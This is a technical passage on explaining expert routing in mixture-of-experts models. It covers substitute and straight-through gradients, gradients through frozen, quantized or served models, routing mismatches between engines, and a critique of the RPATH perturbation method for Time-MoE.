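DenseMixer beat the conventional gradient on all five tasks with both Qwen and OLMoE, which suggests that the outputs of unselected experts contain useful information for training. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the law, translation and summary tests have only 100 items each and a language model graded them. Leaving the router untouched also beat conventional training on four of the five Qwen tasks, so the conventional router gradient apparently helped little in this setting.

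### Relaxed and fully soft routing

A relaxation replaces the jump with a slope in the forward pass too. One simple version, which *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses to estimate how busy each expert is, turns the margin into a probability:

P(expert e runs) = Φ(mₑ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and σ sets how gradual the rise is. By the chain rule, the gradient of this probability with respect to the hidden state is the margin's gradient multiplied by a positive number. So for one decision at one router, both gradients rank the entries of the hidden state in the same order.

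Only the size of the gradient changes, and it depends heavily on σ. For expert 3 in the toy router, which has a margin of 0.02, the multiplier is 3.9 at σ = 0.1, 5.4 at σ = 0.01 and 0.03 at σ = 0.005. The hard model doesn't determine which of these is right, so an analyst who wants to explain the selection may as well use the margin itself.

ReMoE passes each logit through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An expert's weight grows from zero as its logit rises above zero, so the output doesn't jump when the expert becomes active. The number of active experts can vary from token to token. Fully soft routing runs every expert on every token and weights their outputs with a softmax. It has an ordinary gradient wherever the experts do, but gpt-oss-120b would have to run 128 experts per layer instead of 4.

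### A substitute gradient in a two-expert layer

The one-dimensional layer used earlier for Integrated Gradients makes it easy to test whether these derivatives can explain a hard model. Expert 1 returns x and has a logit of 0.6. Expert 2 returns x + 1 and has a logit of x. The layer runs only the expert with the higher logit and gives it a weight of 1.

At x = 0.5, expert 1 runs and the output is 0.5. Raising x to 0.55 keeps expert 1 and adds 0.05 to the output. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.7 brings in expert 2, and the output rises by 1.2, to 1.7.

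For the soft derivative, let p be the softmax probability of expert 2:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 0.6)/T))

T is a temperature, and lower values make the transition sharper. A straight-through rule that uses both experts' outputs gives the slope

1 + (E₂(x) − E₁(x)) · p(1 − p)/T

The difference between the experts' outputs is always 1 here. A rule like Intern-S1-Pro's, which uses only the selected expert's output, gives 1 − E₁(x) · p(1 − p)/T instead.

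| Method | Slope at x = 0.5 | Predicted rise at x = 0.55 | Predicted rise at x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Straight-through, both experts, T = 1 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Straight-through, both experts, T = 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Straight-through, both experts, T = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Straight-through, selected expert only, T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
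| Actual rise in the hard layer | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |

No temperature gives an accurate estimate for both changes. At T = 0.05, the estimate is three times too large for the small change and about half the true value for the large one. The slope at x = 0.5 is at most 3.24 at any temperature, so the prediction for x = 0.7 is at most 0.65. If only the selected expert's output is used, the estimated effect of routing has the wrong sign, because it includes the loss of expert 1's output as that expert's probability falls but not the gain from expert 2.

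Unlike the ordinary gradient, the rule that uses both outputs shows that switching to expert 2 would raise the output, but only because the software ran expert 2 at x = 0.5. An analyst who has done that can compare the two outputs, 0.5 and 1.5, directly. Together with expert 2's margin of −0.1, this comparison shows that raising x by 0.1 will add a jump of 1 to the output, which is more useful to know than any slope in the table.

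In a full model, an analyst can still use a substitute gradient to suggest which words or components to test. The analyst then has to change them in the hard model and record both the selected experts and the output. Zhao and colleagues instead checked gradient estimators directly, on an artificial task with 10 experts and k = 5. There were only 252 possible sets of experts, so they could compute the exact gradient of the expected loss and compare the estimators with it. On average, ProbMoE's gradient had a cosine distance of 0.097 from the exact one (0 means the same direction) and DenseMixer's had 0.135, although the spread across random seeds was large. However, the expected loss is an average over randomly drawn sets of experts, whereas the deployed model always takes the top k. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the estimator is accurate for a model that selects experts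 at random.

How well a substitute gradient works also depends on the forward rule it is paired with. When Zhao and colleagues combined random selection with DenseMixer's backward rule on OLMoE, mathematics accuracy was 46.6%, versus 50.2% when they used the slopes of the selection probabilities. If such a mismatch hurts training, there is little reason to assume that a gradient designed for one rule will explain decisions made under another.

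### Explaining a softened copy

An analyst could also replace the router with a soft one and explain the resulting model, rather than combine a hard forward pass with soft slopes. The gradients would then be real, but they would be gradients of a different model. With T = 1, the softened two-expert layer returns 0.975 at x = 0.5, where the hard layer returns 0.5. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.7, the softened layer's output rises by 0.25, compared with 1.2 for the hard layer.

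An Integrated Gradients explanation of the softened layer can pass the completeness check and still be wrong for the hard layer. As x goes from 0 to 1, the softened layer's output rises from 0.354 to 1.599. Integrated Gradients assigns x a score of 1.244, which matches that rise up to rounding, but the hard layer's output rises by 2.

Lowering the temperature brings the softened layer closer to the hard one. At T = 0.01, the softened layer's output also rises by almost exactly 2, and Integrated Gradients includes the jump it misses in the hard layer. But nearly all of the extra slope lies in a narrow band around x = 0.6, so averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced midpoints gives a score of only 1.13, while a thousand midpoints give 2.00. A language model has many such bands in every layer and at every token.

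When k is above 1, a softmax over all the experts doesn't converge to the hard model as its temperature falls. In the three-expert router, the hard layer gives experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.545 and 0.455, but the softmax approaches a weight of 1 on expert 1. A faithful relaxation has to soften the selection mask and keep the gate-weight formula, for example by multiplying each expert's exponentiated logit by Φ(mₑ/σ) before normalizing. Close to a boundary, even this relaxation passes later layers a blend of expert outputs that the hard model never produces.

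Changing the selection rule can also make a trained model noticeably worse. ReMoE scored low on Qwen1.5-MoE because it put a continuous router into a model trained with top-k selection, and fine-tuning didn't make up the difference on four of the five tasks. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, OLMoE models fine-tuned with eight experts per token were switched to a rule that selects between four and eight. They used about five on average, and mathematics accuracy fell from 45.9% to 38.6% after conventional fine-tuning and from 47.0% to 39.0% after fine-tuning with DenseMixer. The new rule still makes hard selections, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of softening, but it shows that a model's behavior can depend on the selection rule it was trained with.

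If developers deploy the soft router itself, the objection disappears, because its gradient then describes the model people actually use.

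## Does freezing or deploying a model take the gradient away?

Freezing a model does not take its gradients away, because explaining a routing decision doesn't require updating the weights. An analyst who holds the weights can keep all of them constant and still differentiate a routing margin with respect to the input or an activation. In PyTorch, a common framework for running open models, the calculation looks roughly like this:

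```
for weight in model.weights:
    weight.requires_grad = False      # frozen: no weight gets a gradient

x = model.embed(prompt).detach()
x.requires_grad = True                # the input gets one instead

logits = router_logits(model, x, layer=20, token=-1)
margin = logits[e] - logits[r]        # e: expert to explain, r: its rival
margin.backward()

scores = (x.grad * x).sum(dim=-1)     # one signed score per prompt token
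```

The first two lines freeze the model. The call to `backward` computes gradients from the router in layer 20 down to the embeddings without changing the weights. Training would also compute a gradient for each weight and then use an optimizer to update the weights. Skipping those steps saves memory, since the weight gradients alone would take about 234 GB for gpt-oss-120b at 16 bits each. To credit an internal activation instead of the input, the analyst requests a gradient at that activation.

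Abraha and Lucet's statement that gradient approaches fail for frozen deployed models is therefore wrong about freezing, and their own setup didn't rule out gradients either. They ran Time-MoE-50M, which is available on Hugging Face, in PyTorch on their own GPUs, and in one experiment they added noise to its hidden states at three different layers. Anyone with that much access can also backpropagate through the model. The input is even easier to differentiate than text because it is a series of 96 numbers, which, unlike words, can be changed slightly. There are still good reasons to avoid gradients here, mainly that they miss the moment when one expert replaces another.

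### What freezing does rule out

Some measures do need the weights to change. Janati and colleagues, for example, chose which experts to delete from Mixtral using the change in each expert's router weights during brief training, which took 500 steps in their main runs. If no weights are updated, every expert scores zero on this measure.

Janati and colleagues tested two variants that keep the router frozen. In both, they trained small add-ons elsewhere in the model and measured how far each expert's router logits moved on held-out text. After they deleted half the experts, the model scored 28.04% on MMLU-Pro with the better variant, about the same as the 27.54% from training the router directly. An analyst can use either measure on a model that its developer has frozen, as long as the analyst can train a copy.

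The same experiment shows in practice that gradients pass through frozen weights. Janati and colleagues kept Mixtral's original weights fixed, stored them at 4 bits each and trained only the add-ons. The gradient of the loss could reach an early router's add-on only by passing back through every later layer, including the frozen 4-bit experts.

### Why serving systems return no gradients

Deploying a model is a bigger obstacle to computing gradients than freezing it. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang answer many requests at once and gain speed partly by leaving out what a backward pass needs.

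The simplest way to reduce the work of running a model is a software setting such as PyTorch's inference mode, which doesn't record the operations in the forward run. A backward run needs that record, called the computation graph, along with intermediate values from the forward run. An analyst with the weights can leave inference mode off. Doing so doesn't change the forward run's arithmetic, so it shouldn't change the routing.

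Keeping the graph takes memory because the intermediate values must be stored until the backward run uses them. A common way to reduce this is to store only the hidden states at the start of each layer and recompute the rest when needed, which adds roughly one more forward run. For a 1,000-token prompt in gpt-oss-120b, the stored hidden states take about 207 MB at 16 bits per number. Routing stays the same if the recomputation repeats the original arithmetic.

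The weights take far more space. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took about 72 GB to load at 16 bits, which fits on one large accelerator, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B took about 752 GB, split across several accelerators.

Serving engines also replace standard operations with optimized kernels, GPU programs that combine several steps. For example, vLLM selects the experts for some low-precision models inside a fused FlashInfer kernel. Gradients can't be computed through a kernel if nobody has written a backward version of it. A research framework can use standard operations that have derivatives, but these may round or add numbers differently from the optimized kernels.

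A layer with low-precision weights still has a gradient with respect to its input. Once the software has converted the 4-bit weights back to numbers it can multiply with, the layer is an ordinary linear map. Some 8-bit formats also round the activations, which is more of a problem. A rounded activation stays constant and then jumps, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere. The backward pass then has to ignore the rounding, which makes it a straight-through estimator. An analyst can avoid this by loading a 16-bit version of the weights, if the developer has published one, but that version may route many tokens differently from the quantized model.

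Deployments of large models also spread the experts over many GPUs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. vLLM calls this expert parallelism, and it sends each token's hidden state to the GPUs that hold its experts. Splitting up the experts doesn't prevent differentiation, since training systems routinely send gradients between machines, but serving engines have no need to. Running a research copy on fewer machines removes this obstacle, though it again changes the order in which the software adds numbers.

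### How differently a research copy routes

The order of addition matters because computers round after each addition. Between 1 and 2, numbers in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. If the software adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. Such errors stay small in most networks, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can change which experts run. The toy router's margin of 0.02 between logits of 0.82 and 0.80 is only about five bfloat16 steps, since the steps are half as large between 0.5 and 1.

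The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, where developers face the same problem as the analyst because a fast serving engine generates the answers and a separate training engine with the same weights computes the gradients. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the serving engine SGLang, then passed the same text through the training engine Megatron and compared the selected experts. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. On average, a token's experts differed at about six of the model's 48 routers.

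In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how such disagreements affect a model's predictions. In a model without experts, the engines' output scores differed only by amounts consistent with rounding. The mixture-of-experts model also had a small number of much larger differences, which became more common as the engines disagreed in more layers.

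An explanation computed in a research copy will therefore usually concern the decision that the served model made, but over a long prompt the copy will almost certainly make some decisions differently, most likely where the logits are nearly tied. Suppose rounding changes the toy logits to 0.808 for expert 3 and 0.812 for expert 2. The copy now selects expert 2, and expert 3's margin changes from +0.02 to −0.004. The margin's gradient at the router's input is still (0.5, −0.6), because it depends only on the router's weights, so it still correctly identifies what favors each expert. Gradients further back in the network will differ, however, if earlier routers chose other experts.

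*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) describes systems that make two engines' results match exactly by fixing the order of every addition. However, to reduce traffic, some communication software sums a token's expert outputs on each GPU, and then within each group of GPUs, before sending them on. This rules out a fixed order over the individual experts. Using a common order can also reduce training throughput by up to 91%, which is a serious loss when training a model but may be acceptable when explaining a few prompts.

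The version of the research software may matter less. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* found numerically identical router computations in versions 5.3 to 5.14 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

#### Other people's requests

A served model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Engines process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can determine which kernel runs and therefore how it rounds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests that varied the batch around a prompt and counted the different answers. Over five repeats, gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8 different answers per test and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two. Of two conventional models, Qwen3-14B also gave two, and Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time.

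Batching thus affects models with and without experts. The four models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of routing, and the tests didn't record which experts ran. The results therefore don't show that other people's requests change a token's experts, though they plausibly do sometimes.

#### Precision

Changing the precision of the weights has a larger effect than changing engines. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, ran three models at 16 bits and again after compressing them to 8 and 4 bits. The table shows how many of the selected experts changed per token in an average layer.

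| Model | Experts selected | Changed at 8 bits | Changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.80 changes per layer means that about 38 of the 384 experts a token passes through are different. Repeated runs at the same precision were identical to the last bit, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. In OLMoE, nearly all the changes involved experts ranked around eighth and ninth, on either side of the cutoff.

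Keeping the router at full precision only partly prevents quantization from changing which experts are selected. When Sakthivel and colleagues did this in OLMoE, with the rest of the model at 4 bits, the difference in selections fell by 20%. The remaining difference came from errors in the hidden states that reached the router. Compressing just the first two of the model's 16 layers produced more than half of the full effect.

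These changes in expert selection may do little harm to the model's predictions. Sakthivel and colleagues ran OLMoE with its 16-bit weights but forced it to use the experts that the 4-bit version had selected. The loss rose by only 2.7% of the amount it rose under full 4-bit compression. This fits the evidence from Engmann and colleagues that most of OLMoE's experts are expendable on most tokens. However, *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that for 3-bit versions of Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the changed selections alone made predictions significantly worse. The results need not conflict, because Mixtral selects two experts per token, so one change replaces half the selection.

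But even a harmless change matters for an explanation. If the served model ran expert 12 and the copy ran expert 40, explaining why the copy ran expert 40 doesn't explain why the served model ran expert 12, no matter how similar their answers are.

The copy should therefore use the served model's precision, which is easy to get wrong. From version 5, Transformers packs a layer's experts into combined blocks that bitsandbytes, a popular compression tool, does not recognize. Sakthivel and colleagues found that bitsandbytes leaves these experts uncompressed without warning, so an analyst could mistake a model whose experts are still at 16 bits for a 4-bit one. They used an older version of Transformers and made their software stop if compression left any expert's weights unchanged.

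### What a gradient costs

Javat and Kazakov timed gradient scores against Li and colleagues' forward-only decomposition, which scores components captured during a forward run. Each test covered four routing decisions on one GPU, with a batch size of eight. In the models with a running record, the same forward run saves each layer's update and produces the scores.

| Model | Forward run with capture | Scoring afterwards | Gradient extraction |
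|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, ordinary | 0.75 s | 0.15 s | 1.15 s |
| Gemma, ordinary | 0.85 s | 0.08 s | 1.32 s |
| SmolLM2, with running record | 0.25 s | included | 3.21 s |
| Gemma, with running record | 0.43 s | included | 1.26 s |

For the ordinary models, the forward-only method took about 0.9 seconds in total, not much less than the gradient method. But the gradient method needs another backward run for each additional decision, while the forward-only method can score the components it has already captured again. If the times scale in proportion, 100 decisions in the ordinary SmolLM2 model would take about 29 seconds with gradients and 5 seconds with the forward-only method. The gradient scores better predicted the effects of removing components. These are small pilot measurements, and Javat and Kazakov caution against treating them as a general ranking of the methods' speed.

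Avoiding gradients isn't always faster. Abraha and Lucet needed about 50 milliseconds to record the routing for one series, but 2 to 5 seconds to find the parts of the input that affected one expert's weight, and another 3 to 8 seconds to look for changes that would alter its selection. Their model is smaller, with about 50 million active parameters, compared with 294 to 411 million in Javat and Kazakov's models. The comparison isn't direct, because Abraha and Lucet's method changes the input and measures the effect, whereas a gradient only predicts it. Most of the time is spent running the model repeatedly, and Abraha and Lucet estimate that a reduced version would take less than 2 seconds per expert.

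### Gradients without holding the weights

An analyst who can't load a large model may still be able to get its gradients from a service that hosts it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that runs large open models and gives users remote access to their activations, gradients and parameters. Users write ordinary PyTorch operations with the NNsight package, which can run the same experiment locally or on NDIF's machines. NDIF says this lets researchers examine and modify a model's internals without having their own copy of the weights.

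Access is free with a registered key. NDIF lists several sizes of Llama 3.1, which has no routers, and "DeepSeek-R1 models". The full DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, but developers also use the name for smaller conventional models trained on its answers, so it's worth checking which one is running. A backward pass through the full model would also need a lot of memory on the host's servers.

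NDIF contrasts its service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which let users send inputs and read outputs but not observe or alter the computation in between.

### Routing traces from serving engines

Serving engines can now also report which experts they used. Developers added this for reinforcement learning, so that the training engine could reuse the serving engine's selections. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes a setting that returns the indices of the selected experts for every layer and token, including prompt tokens. In tests, the setting reduced throughput by about 2% and did not affect accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, gets the same kind of record from SGLang.

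Some hosted services also offer traces. Fireworks AI's *Inference for RL rollouts* describes an `include_routing_matrix` option for the company's regular text-completion and chat interfaces. The option returns the experts selected for each token in every mixture-of-experts layer.

Routing traces are small enough for individual analyses. For gpt-oss-120b, a trace has 144 expert IDs per token, so 30,000 tokens would take about 17 MB in the 32-bit format that *Miles v0.1* describes. But if vLLM reuses stored results for the start of a prompt, it records −1 for those positions instead of expert IDs. If it interrupts a request and resumes it later, the trace may be missing altogether.

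A trace can make a research copy follow the served model more closely. In the method Ma and colleagues developed for training, the copy runs the experts listed in the trace but computes their gate weights by applying the softmax to its own logits for those experts.

The gate weights and everything else between the discrete selections still have gradients, so the analyst can backpropagate through the copy using the experts the served model chose. With this replay, the estimated KL divergence between the two engines' predictions fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a conventional model. *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller reduction of about 38% on a different measure of the mismatch in token probabilities. Some mismatch can remain because replay makes both engines use the same experts, but rounding inside those experts can still differ.

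vLLM's traces don't include router scores, so they don't show whether an expert was selected by a wide margin or a tiny one. The copy can supply an estimate. If an expert in the trace has a margin of −0.004 in the copy, the served model probably selected it by a similarly small amount, and rounding may have decided the choice. A margin of −2 would more likely mean that the copy has the wrong weights, precision or prompt.

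## How can routing be explained without gradients when the router can be read?

An analyst who can record a router's logits can change the input, run the model again and compare the experts selected in each run. This needs no derivatives, and comparing complete runs captures the jumps that gradients miss. However, it takes many runs, and the changed inputs may be unlike anything the model was trained on. The main example is RPATH, which Abraha and Lucet built for forecasting models. Those models' weights were frozen, but gradients could have been used too.

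### How RPATH builds an explanation

RPATH starts with an ordinary forward pass of Time-MoE-50M on a series of 96 values. Hooks record the router logits, from which the software works out which experts ran in each layer and their weights. For each series, Abraha and Lucet picked one time step and explained the three experts with the highest weights at that step across all layers.

RPATH measures how much each part of the series influenced an expert by replacing a window of consecutive values with zeros, rerunning the model and recording the absolute change in the expert's weight. It then moves the window five steps along and repeats the process. Suppose the weight is 0.70 for the original series, 0.66 with steps 10 to 19 masked and 0.40 with steps 50 to 59 masked. The changes are 0.04 and 0.30, so the later window has more influence on the expert's weight. Each time step gets a saliency score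 that combines the changes from every window covering it. RPATH does this with windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps and takes a weighted average.

A second stage tests whether the salient windows affect the selection. RPATH tries 13 perturbations on them: smoothing at three strengths, noise at two levels, two frequency filters, two reductions in amplitude, linear interpolation, and replacing the values with their mean, zeros or a reversed trend. It keeps the perturbation that changes the expert's weight most, favoring small edits, and checks whether the layer now selects a different pair of experts.

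RPATH depends on the hooks, so it is gradient-free but not black-box. It would also work on a hosted model that returned router scores for edited inputs. A trace listing only the selected experts would show when the selection changed, but not the smaller changes in weight that RPATH uses to build its maps.

### Which weight the map explains

RPATH calculates an expert's weight with a softmax over the two selected experts. The model itself uses a different rule, according to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Time-MoE*. It applies the softmax to all eight experts and keeps the top two values as they are, and it also has a shared expert that always runs. With only two experts in the softmax, RPATH's weight for the first is

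w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

This depends only on the gap between the two selected experts. The third-ranked expert, which could replace one of them, has no effect on w until it is selected. A window can therefore score highly by shifting weight between the two selected experts, even if it brings neither closer to being dropped. Gate gradients have the same problem. Measuring the change in the routing margin instead would avoid it and require no extra runs, since the hooks already record all eight logits.

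Choosing the experts with the highest weights also favors decisions that are hard to reverse. An expert with a weight of 0.9 leads the second-ranked expert by 2.2 in logits and the third by at least as much.

### What changed the selection

The main test covered 100 series, 20 from each of four transformer-temperature datasets and one weather dataset. With three experts per series, this gave 300 expert-series pairs. Some later tests added electricity-use and road-traffic data, for a total of 420 pairs. The table shows how often the layer's two selected experts changed.

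| What RPATH perturbed | Pairs | Selection changed |
|---|---|---|
| Salient windows, all 13 perturbations available | 300 | 79.0% |
| Salient windows, gentle perturbations only | 300 | 4.3% |
| Most salient region | 420 | 50.0% |
| Least salient region | 420 | 24.0% |
| Regions from RPATH's map, in the comparison of maps | 420 | 50.5% |
| Whole series (a uniform map) | 420 | 48.1% |
| Regions from masking one step at a time | 420 | 47.4% |
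| Regions from a random map | 420 | 38.3% |

Abraha and Lucet give more prominence to the finding that gentle perturbations (smoothing, interpolation and replacement with the mean) changed the selection in 1 of 300 cases, while aggressive ones (zeros, noise and trend reversal) changed it in 299 of 300. They call this a 300-fold "Stability Gap" and conclude that the router's selection changes only when an edit destroys the signal's structure.

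These two counts are hard to reconcile with the table. If aggressive perturbations had changed the selection for 299 of 300 pairs, the overall rate should be at least 99.7%, not 79.0%. The counts add up to exactly 300, so they may record which kind of perturbation RPATH kept for each pair rather than two separate success rates. The gentle-only test is easier to interpret. Gentle perturbations alone succeeded for 13 of 300 pairs (4.3%), and the full set succeeded about 18 times as often.

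Even that gap could reflect the size of the edits rather than their kind. Smoothing a window whose values are 30, 31, 30 and 29 moves each by less than 1, while replacing them with zeros moves each by about 30. A router that responded only to the size of a change would produce the same pattern. Showing that structure matters would require edits of both kinds that move the values by similar amounts.

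Comparing regions gives better evidence because it tests whether the map picks out the regions that affect the selection. Perturbing the most salient region changed the selection about twice as often as perturbing the least salient one. The difference held in six of the seven datasets, but on Weather both rates were 66.7%. Without Weather, perturbing the most salient region changed the selection in 170 of 360 pairs (47%), compared with 61 of 360 (17%) for the least salient.

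RPATH scored 50.5% against 48.1% for a uniform map, a lead of only about ten pairs that could easily be chance. Matching the uniform map still has some value, because RPATH did so with smaller edits, while a uniform map lets the software alter the whole series. Masking one step at a time did nearly as well, though, and its maps usually marked only about one step in 96. That step was the same for every expert and may be the one whose routing the test measured. The router for a given step takes that step's hidden state as input, so altering the step's value is an obvious way to change which experts are selected.

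A changed selection also doesn't always mean that the explained expert stopped running, since the other selected expert may have been replaced instead. RPATH's validity score is 1 when the explained expert drops out and usually lower otherwise, and it averaged 0.377 in the comparison of maps. The explained expert therefore dropped out in at most 37.7% of pairs, while the selection changed in 50.5%, so it kept running in at least a quarter of the changed selections.

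The tests show that smoothing-like edits rarely changed the selection and that the regions RPATH's maps highlighted were usually more influential than the ones they ranked lowest. They don't show that RPATH's more elaborate parts are needed. A single window size gave a slightly higher confidence score than four (0.879 against 0.856) with a quarter of the runs.

### What a zero means to the model

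How unusual zeros are as an input depends on the scale of the series. The usage example in the official Time-MoE code subtracts each series's mean and divides by its standard deviation before running the model, then reverses both steps for the forecast. After this scaling, the mean of the series is zero, so replacing a window with zeros would be a mild edit, much the same as replacing it with the overall mean.

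The forecast errors suggest a scaling mistake. On the Weather data, the mean squared error was 974,341, almost exactly 987 squared, and the values in the Weather series that Abraha and Lucet plot are all close to 990. Forecasts near zero would produce an error of that size, so either the model received unscaled values or nobody converted its forecasts back.

If the inputs were unscaled, the Weather results have a simple explanation. Shi and colleagues turn each value x into a vector with the formula

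Swish(Wx) ⊗ (Vx), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

W and V are learned, and ⊗ multiplies matching entries. For large x, each entry either stays close to zero or grows with x², and the RMSNorm step that follows removes the overall scale. Values of 988 and 992 would so give nearly the same normalized vector, and zeroing any window would stand out about as much as zeroing any other, which would explain why location made no difference.

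A zero input gives a vector of zeros, because the formula has no constant term. The model probably saw some zeros in training, but not long runs of them. Shi and colleagues discarded stretches of training data in which more than 20% of the values were zero or repeated the previous value. A 96-step series with 10 zeroed steps would pass this check, and one with 40 would fail it. RPATH's longest masks therefore produce inputs outside the model's training data, while its shorter masks produce inputs that are unusual but not clearly outside it.

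Abraha and Lucet also built maps using the mean or matched noise instead of zeros, and in 92% of cases the maps differed by less than 5%. In the second stage, however, the choice of perturbation made a large difference to how often the selection changed.

### Agreement between experts' maps

Abraha and Lucet compared the maps of the three experts they explained for each series. They measured the overlap between two maps as the number of time steps marked as important in both, divided by the number marked in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.677. They interpret this as experts in different layers checking the same features, like a "verification committee".

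High overlap is weak evidence that a map is correct. Masking one step at a time gave an overlap of 0.994, but only because it produced the same map for every expert. Random maps overlapped by 0.339, compared with 0.566 for RPATH in that seven-dataset test, so chance accounts for a good part of any overlap figure.

Some agreement is also inevitable because the layers aren't independent. Each router after the first reads a hidden state that earlier layers produced from the same masked series, so a mask that removes a large spike can change the routing in every layer even if no expert's output serves as a check on another's. In the four temperature datasets, the maps for layers 8 and 11 overlapped by 0.842, while those for layer 0 overlapped with them by only about 0.5. Abraha and Lucet point out that distance between layers can't be the whole explanation, because layer 0 agreed closely with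 layers 6 and 9 on the Weather data, but that is also the dataset on which the maps failed to find a more influential region.

They also replaced the learned routing with uniform weights, and the overlap fell to zero. It had to, because no mask can change an expert's weight in that setup, so every map is blank. They still take the result as a sign that agreement comes from learned routing.

Agreement was also a poor guide to forecast quality. Across all the data, series with more overlap had larger errors, but this came from the enormous errors on Weather. Within the temperature and weather datasets, more agreement went weakly with smaller errors (pooled rank correlation −0.154). In a more direct test, zeroing the 20 most salient steps increased the forecast error in 91 of 140 series. This would be stronger evidence about the maps if the test had also zeroed the 20 least salient steps for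 comparison.

### The comparison with Moirai-MoE

Abraha and Lucet also tested Moirai-MoE, the forecasting model that selects experts by their distance to cluster centroids. Its maps overlapped by 0.417. Gentle perturbations changed its routing on 100% of inputs, compared with the disputed 0.3% for Time-MoE-50M. Abraha and Lucet recommend learned routers to anyone who needs stable routing.

The 100% figure exaggerates the difference because an input counts as changed if any one of its selections changes. Only about 20% of individual selections changed. Moirai-MoE has six layers and selects two experts in each, so one token involves 12 selections. If each selection had an independent 20% chance of changing, 93% of tokens would show at least one change.

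Their separate noise test of Time-MoE-50M errs in the other direction, toward overstating stability. For each layer, it lists every expert that ran at any of the 96 time steps and counts the routing as stable if noise leaves the list unchanged. A layer makes 192 selections from eight experts, so many steps can switch experts without changing the list. The average stability of 0.968 is therefore compatible with a fair amount of switching.

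Moirai-MoE may well be more sensitive, but its routing rule isn't the only possible cause. It also has half as many layers, and 32 experts per layer instead of eight, which probably leaves more experts close to the cutoff. Abraha and Lucet acknowledge that they can't separate these factors. Their comparison also includes a larger model, Time-MoE-200M, whose maps overlapped by 0.804. They say this model has 24 layers, while Shi and colleagues list 12.

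### Finite differences

Masking measures the effect of a large change. An analyst who wants a slope but can't run the model backwards can estimate it with finite differences, by moving one input slightly up and then slightly down:

slope ≈ (F(x + h) − F(x − h)) / 2h

This central difference takes two runs per input, so a 96-step series needs 192 forward runs. It suits time series much better than text. In gpt-oss-120b, each token's embedding has 2,880 entries, so a 100-token prompt would need 576,000 runs.

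Rounding makes the step size h difficult to choose. In bfloat16, an expert weight between 0.5 and 1 can be off by about 0.002. With h = 0.01, two such errors can shift the estimated slope by 0.2. A larger step reduces the effect of rounding but averages the slope over more of the curve. Running the model at 32 bits makes rounding a minor concern.

Changes of expert cause much larger errors. Take the layer used earlier, which outputs x when x is below 0.6 and x + 1 otherwise. Its slope is 1 on both sides of the boundary. At x = 0.6, a step of 0.01 gives

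(1.61 − 0.59) / 0.02 = 51

and a step of 0.001 gives 501. In general, a step that straddles a jump of size J adds J/2h to the estimate, so a smaller step makes the error worse. At x = 0.5, on the other hand, a step of 0.05 doesn't reach the boundary. It gives a slope of 1 and no sign of the jump.

A change of experts between the two runs of a pair is easy to detect if the analyst records the routing as well as the output. If both runs use the same experts throughout, dividing the difference in output by 2h gives an ordinary slope estimate. If they don't, the analyst should report the difference without dividing it. Differentiating the routing margin instead of the output avoids the jump at that router, but not jumps from earlier layers.

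### Masking and Shapley values

Masking one window at a time can miss redundant causes. Suppose an expert has a weight of 0.3 if either of two spikes appears in the series, and 0 if neither does. When both spikes are present, masking either one alone leaves the weight at 0.3. Both spikes therefore get a score of zero, even though the expert runs only because of them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging over different starting points. The analyst begins with everything masked and reveals the windows one by one in random order, recording how much the output changes each time. A window's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

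φᵢ = average of F(windows revealed so far, plus i) − F(windows revealed so far)

In the example, whichever spike appears first contributes 0.3 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.15.

The contributions in any single order add up to the difference between the fully masked series and the original. Shapley values therefore have the completeness property that Integrated Gradients loses when experts change. In the layer with a boundary at 0.6, the Shapley value of x for a move from 0 to 1 is the full rise of 2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1. When several inputs together cause a switch, averaging over orders divides the jump among them.

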